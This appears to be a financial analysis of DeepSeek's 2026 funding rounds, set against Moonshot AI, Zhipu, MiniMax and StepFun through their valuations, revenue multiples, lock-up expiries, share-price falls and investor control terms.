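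On 6 October, 红星资本局's *月之暗面已完成IPO前最后一轮融资，正推进明年第一季度赴港上市* (2026) reported that Moonshot had finished its last round before its IPO at a valuation of about $50 billion. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, gave the same figure a day later. Neither article states the amount raised or whether the valuation includes it. July's $50 billion valuation was pre-money, so October's probably is too.

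Relative to revenue, DeepSeek's summer valuation was close to Moonshot's but probably higher. DeepSeek's valuation was 148 to 185 times its annualised revenue in early July. Moonshot's late-July valuation of $50 billion was at most 167 times its annualised revenue, which passed $300 million in mid-June. Moonshot's actual multiple was lower, because that revenue figure predates K3.

DeepSeek's revenue multiple had dropped to about 74 by September, after it raised its prices and its revenue doubled. Moonshot would need annualised revenue of about $675 million to match that, a little over twice its June figure. That seems reachable given the demand for K3 and the model's much higher price per token, but revenue at that level has not been reported.

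Moonshot is also trying to earn money from other companies that run its models. China Money Network reported that Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would host Kimi on their cloud services. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot publishes models that outside companies can run while keeping what customers pay, and these deals would reduce that problem. American politics could interfere, because a White House official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews.

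DeepSeek and Moonshot share many backers. China Money Network names Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital and HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China) as major investors in Moonshot, along with Meituan, China Mobile and CPE, which joined in May. All except Alibaba and HSG also invested in DeepSeek. These shared investors seem to be backing several possible winners, so their presence in DeepSeek's round is weak evidence that they expect it to beat Moonshot. Their stakes in Moonshot also give Liang a practical reason to withhold votes and detailed accounts from them.

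The investment bank CICC is also involved with both companies. It is one of the banks working on Moonshot's listing, and its funds paid about 2 billion yuan for a stake in DeepSeek.

Reports of Moonshot's rounds don't mention investors giving up their votes, as DeepSeek's investors did. But the reports give little detail about Moonshot's contracts, so the prospectus will be better evidence of how much control Yang has. Moonshot has been moving its legal home from offshore to mainland China to satisfy regulators before the listing. DeepSeek didn't need to, because its operating company is already in Hangzhou.

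Moonshot's investors will probably be able to sell sooner than DeepSeek's. Zhipu's employees and some other holders can start selling in January 2027, a year after its Hong Kong listing. On a similar timetable, Moonshot's private backers could sell from early 2028, about a year and a half before DeepSeek's second-round investors are likely to be able to. For someone who wants a 15% annual return, that extra wait makes an otherwise identical stake worth about 19% less.

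Moonshot's choice of Hong Kong fits a pattern Gordon describes. Companies that China regards as national champions, such as Unitree and CXMT, tend to list on the mainland first. Hong Kong has more international investors, but listing there requires approval from China's securities regulator, which may be hard to get for a company working on a strategic technology. If both companies keep to their plans, Moonshot will list first, and its share price will be the best available check on DeepSeek's valuation.

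### What the stock market has paid

Zhipu listed in January at HK$116.2 a share, and MiniMax at HK$165. Zhipu's shares reached HK$1,993 on 29 May, according to 财新网's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026), and both companies' shares then lost nearly half their value in two weeks. Zhipu's recovered to a peak of HK$2,980 on 22 June. At that price, its 446 million shares were worth about $170 billion, more than three times DeepSeek's post-money valuation that month. On 20 October, Zhipu's shares closed at HK$484.8, 84% below the peak.

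Zhipu did not split its shares between June and September, so a split does not explain why they traded at only HK$714 in September, 76% below their peak. If a company exchanges every share for six new ones, each should trade at about a sixth of the old price, and investors lose no money. But Zhipu's monthly return to the Hong Kong exchange lists 487.6 million shares at the end of September, and two sales of new shares account for almost exactly the increase from 446 million. The return does not cover October, so it cannot rule out a split that month.

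Most of these losses came on days when no lock-up ended. Zhipu's first lock-up ended on 8 July, freeing 25.7 million shares held by cornerstone investors, who had bought guaranteed allocations at the listing and agreed to hold them for six months. Zhipu's share price rose that day, by more than 13% according to 鲍 in *解禁日“不跌反涨”近13%后，智谱折价配售315亿港元*, or by 11% according to the news agency 财联社. Holders of nearly 70% of the freed shares had said they would keep them.

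Zhipu then sold 19.78 million new shares in July and 21.97 million in September, together about five times the roughly 8 million shares that the remaining cornerstone investors could have sold. These sales clearly added to the supply, although the cornerstone investors who had promised to keep their shares may also have changed their minds later.

MiniMax's shares fell 17% on 9 July, the day its lock-up ended. Yicai reported that 107 million shares, about 34% of the company, would become saleable that day, when less than 6% had been trading freely. 鲍 put the possible total at 49% by counting more of the investors from before the listing. The shares had already dropped from a high of HK$1,330 to HK$356.8 a week before the lock-up ended, so most of the fall came earlier. Some shareholders presumably sold early because they expected others to sell later.

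MiniMax is the more useful warning for DeepSeek's investors. The partnership from the second round holds about 17% of DeepSeek, and that whole stake could become saleable at once, in 2029 at the earliest. An earlier test will come in January 2027, when about 40% of Zhipu's shares start to become saleable and DeepSeek hopes to be preparing its own listing.

The June peak is also a poor guide to what a whole company is worth because few shares were tradable. Market value is the latest share price times the total number of shares, including those whose owners can't sell, and Zhipu could not have found buyers for $170 billion of its stock at HK$2,980.

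Zhipu raised a similar amount to DeepSeek by selling a smaller stake. 钛媒体's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026) reported that Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) in July by selling 4.25% of the company at HK$1,588 a share. A few weeks earlier, outside investors had received 8.8% of DeepSeek for about $4.6 billion.

Buyers in Zhipu's July share sale had lost 69% by 20 October. Around the time of that sale, JPMorgan had raised its target for the shares to HK$2,000, arguing that the market had not yet fully priced in the "option value" of Zhipu's open-weight models. Prospective investors in DeepSeek made much the same argument about reaching AGI. The market's price for such an option can evidently drop by two-thirds in about three months, though Zhipu's fall doesn't refute the argument.

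Zhipu raised money again in September at less than half July's price. According to 智通财经's *智谱(02513)完成发行合共2196.5万股新H股及本金总额201.4亿元的可换股债券* (2026), it sold shares worth HK$15.7 billion ($2 billion) and 20.14 billion yuan ($3 billion) of convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares. The July and September fundraisings together brought in about $9 billion, so a listed company could raise large sums even while its share price was falling sharply. In October, shares bought at the January listing were still worth about four times their original price.

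The terms of DeepSeek's round did not change during this period, but Zhipu's market value fell, so DeepSeek's pre-money valuation went from 1.1 times Zhipu's market value in early September to 2.5 times on 20 October. DeepSeek's growing revenue may have justified the gap, but an investor who signed in October was paying a price set in July, when the market was much stronger.

### StepFun's paused listing

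StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan in January and nearly $2.5 billion in May. 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) reported that StepFun's main investors had proposed a valuation of up to $12 billion for a Hong Kong listing. The top of that range was about 68 times the roughly 1.2 billion yuan in revenue that StepFun expected for 2026. DeepSeek's multiple of 74 is not directly comparable because it is based on a single strong month of revenue scaled up to a year, rather than a full-year forecast.

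On 4 December Reuters reported that StepFun and another AI company, Infinigence, had paused their plans to list in Hong Kong after the fall of Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, according to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. The authorities were widening their examination of technology investments that the official had supported. StepFun's earlier backers include a Shanghai state investment company, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026).

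The case concerns Shanghai's government, and nothing connects it to DeepSeek, whose state investors are mostly national companies. But it shows that official support can delay a listing as well as help one, so DeepSeek's national standing may not make a Shanghai listing easier, even if investors expect it to.

StepFun has also had trouble with employee options, the problem that first pushed DeepSeek towards outside money. 虎嗅 reported in November that StepFun had notified at least 30 former employees that it would buy back their options. StepFun raised its offer from about $7 to $10 each, but the two sides could not agree and went to court, even though outside investors had already put a price on the company. DeepSeek's researchers would need to know what happens to their own options if they resign before a listing.

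### Why the internet giants are not in the table

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent develop models that compete strongly with DeepSeek's, but they pay for them with money from shopping, advertising, games and cloud services. They don't need to sell part of an AI company to buy chips, so they have no comparable funding round. Tencent's and Alibaba's market values are not very useful for comparison either, because most of their businesses existed long before their language models. In early July, Yicai put Tencent at just under HK$3.91 trillion ($501 billion) and Alibaba at HK$1.81 trillion ($232 billion).

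Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, was rumoured in the summer to be worth tens of billions of dollars, about as much as Baidu's entire market value at the time. Either the rumoured figure was too high or investors were giving almost no value to the rest of Baidu, including its search engine.

The round's scale is clearer when compared with what larger companies spend. ByteDance's agreement with CXMT, for memory alone, is worth $7 billion, nearly as much as DeepSeek's whole first round. At September's price, the Huawei chips reportedly allocated to each of the big internet companies would cost at least 25 billion yuan, over six times as much as DeepSeek's first allocation. The second round allows DeepSeek to buy on a similar scale for a while. After that it may have to return to investors, whereas ByteDance can pay again next year from its profits.

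The gap with the leading American companies is even wider. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annual revenue of about $105 billion in November, according to EconoTimes, roughly a hundred times DeepSeek's September rate. In July, 澎湃新闻 quoted an American start-up founder who referred to Anthropic's "trillion-dollar" valuation. If that is about right, DeepSeek's post-money valuation is roughly 9% of Anthropic's, although its revenue is a much smaller fraction. IT Juzi's June figures also showed lower revenue multiples for both American companies. Investors are paying more per dollar of revenue for DeepSeek, presumably because they expect it to grow faster from its small base.

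### Is it the largest?

The table lists the largest reported private rounds of 2026 by amount raised. Yicai wrote in November that DeepSeek's post-money valuation made the second round the largest venture financing ever secured by a Chinese AI firm, but a valuation doesn't measure the size of a round, since a company could be worth 600 billion yuan and raise very little.

| Round | Reported complete or near completion | Sum (billion dollars) |
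|---|---|---|
| StepFun | January | 0.7 |
| Moonshot AI | May | 2 |
| StepFun | May | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek, first round | June | 7.5, or 4.6 without Liang's money |
| Moonshot AI | July | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek, second round | October | 15.7 |

DeepSeek's first round was already the most any Chinese AI model developer had raised, as Zhang reported in August. It would have exceeded StepFun's May record even without Liang's 20 billion yuan. The second round was about twice the size of the first and more than four times the size of Moonshot's July round.

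The one gap in the comparison is Moonshot's undisclosed final round. At a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, Moonshot would have had to sell about 24% of itself to raise as much as DeepSeek, which is very unlikely for a company that was planning to raise only $3 billion from its listing. DeepSeek's round therefore still seems to be the largest by a Chinese model developer. It is also larger than many stock-market listings, including CXMT's, which raised about $8 billion in Shanghai in July.

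"Venture financing" is a loose description of the round, however. Venture and private-equity funds supplied only about 36% of the money in Hangzhou Chengyan, and the rest came from industrial companies and state-linked investors.

### What else is unusual

DeepSeek's rounds were unusually large, but their quick pace was ordinary for the industry in 2026. StepFun completed two rounds between January and May, and Moonshot completed three between May and October. Yicai nevertheless wrote that the pace of DeepSeek's fundraising had few precedents.

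Liang's control is more distinctive. Anyone who buys Zhipu's shares in Hong Kong gets a vote and can sell the next day. DeepSeek's investors got neither right but still paid a higher price than Zhipu's market value in October would suggest. Gordon had called the first round "a little unusual" for its five-year lock-up and lack of votes. Chinese AI shares were much more expensive then, so persuading investors to accept similar limits in October was harder, yet DeepSeek raised more than three times as much from outsiders.

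Industrial investors are common in Chinese AI, so their presence alone doesn't distinguish DeepSeek's round. StepFun's backers include the phone maker ZTE, the image-sensor maker OmniVision, and Huaqin and Longcheer, which make phones for other brands. These companies fit StepFun's business closely because its models run on phones, more than 42 million of them by early 2026. Those include ZTE's phones, so ZTE is a customer as well as a shareholder. DeepSeek's industrial investors come from a much wider range of industries, including batteries, chips, cars, home appliances and travel. Few of them have as clear a commercial link to DeepSeek as ZTE has to StepFun.
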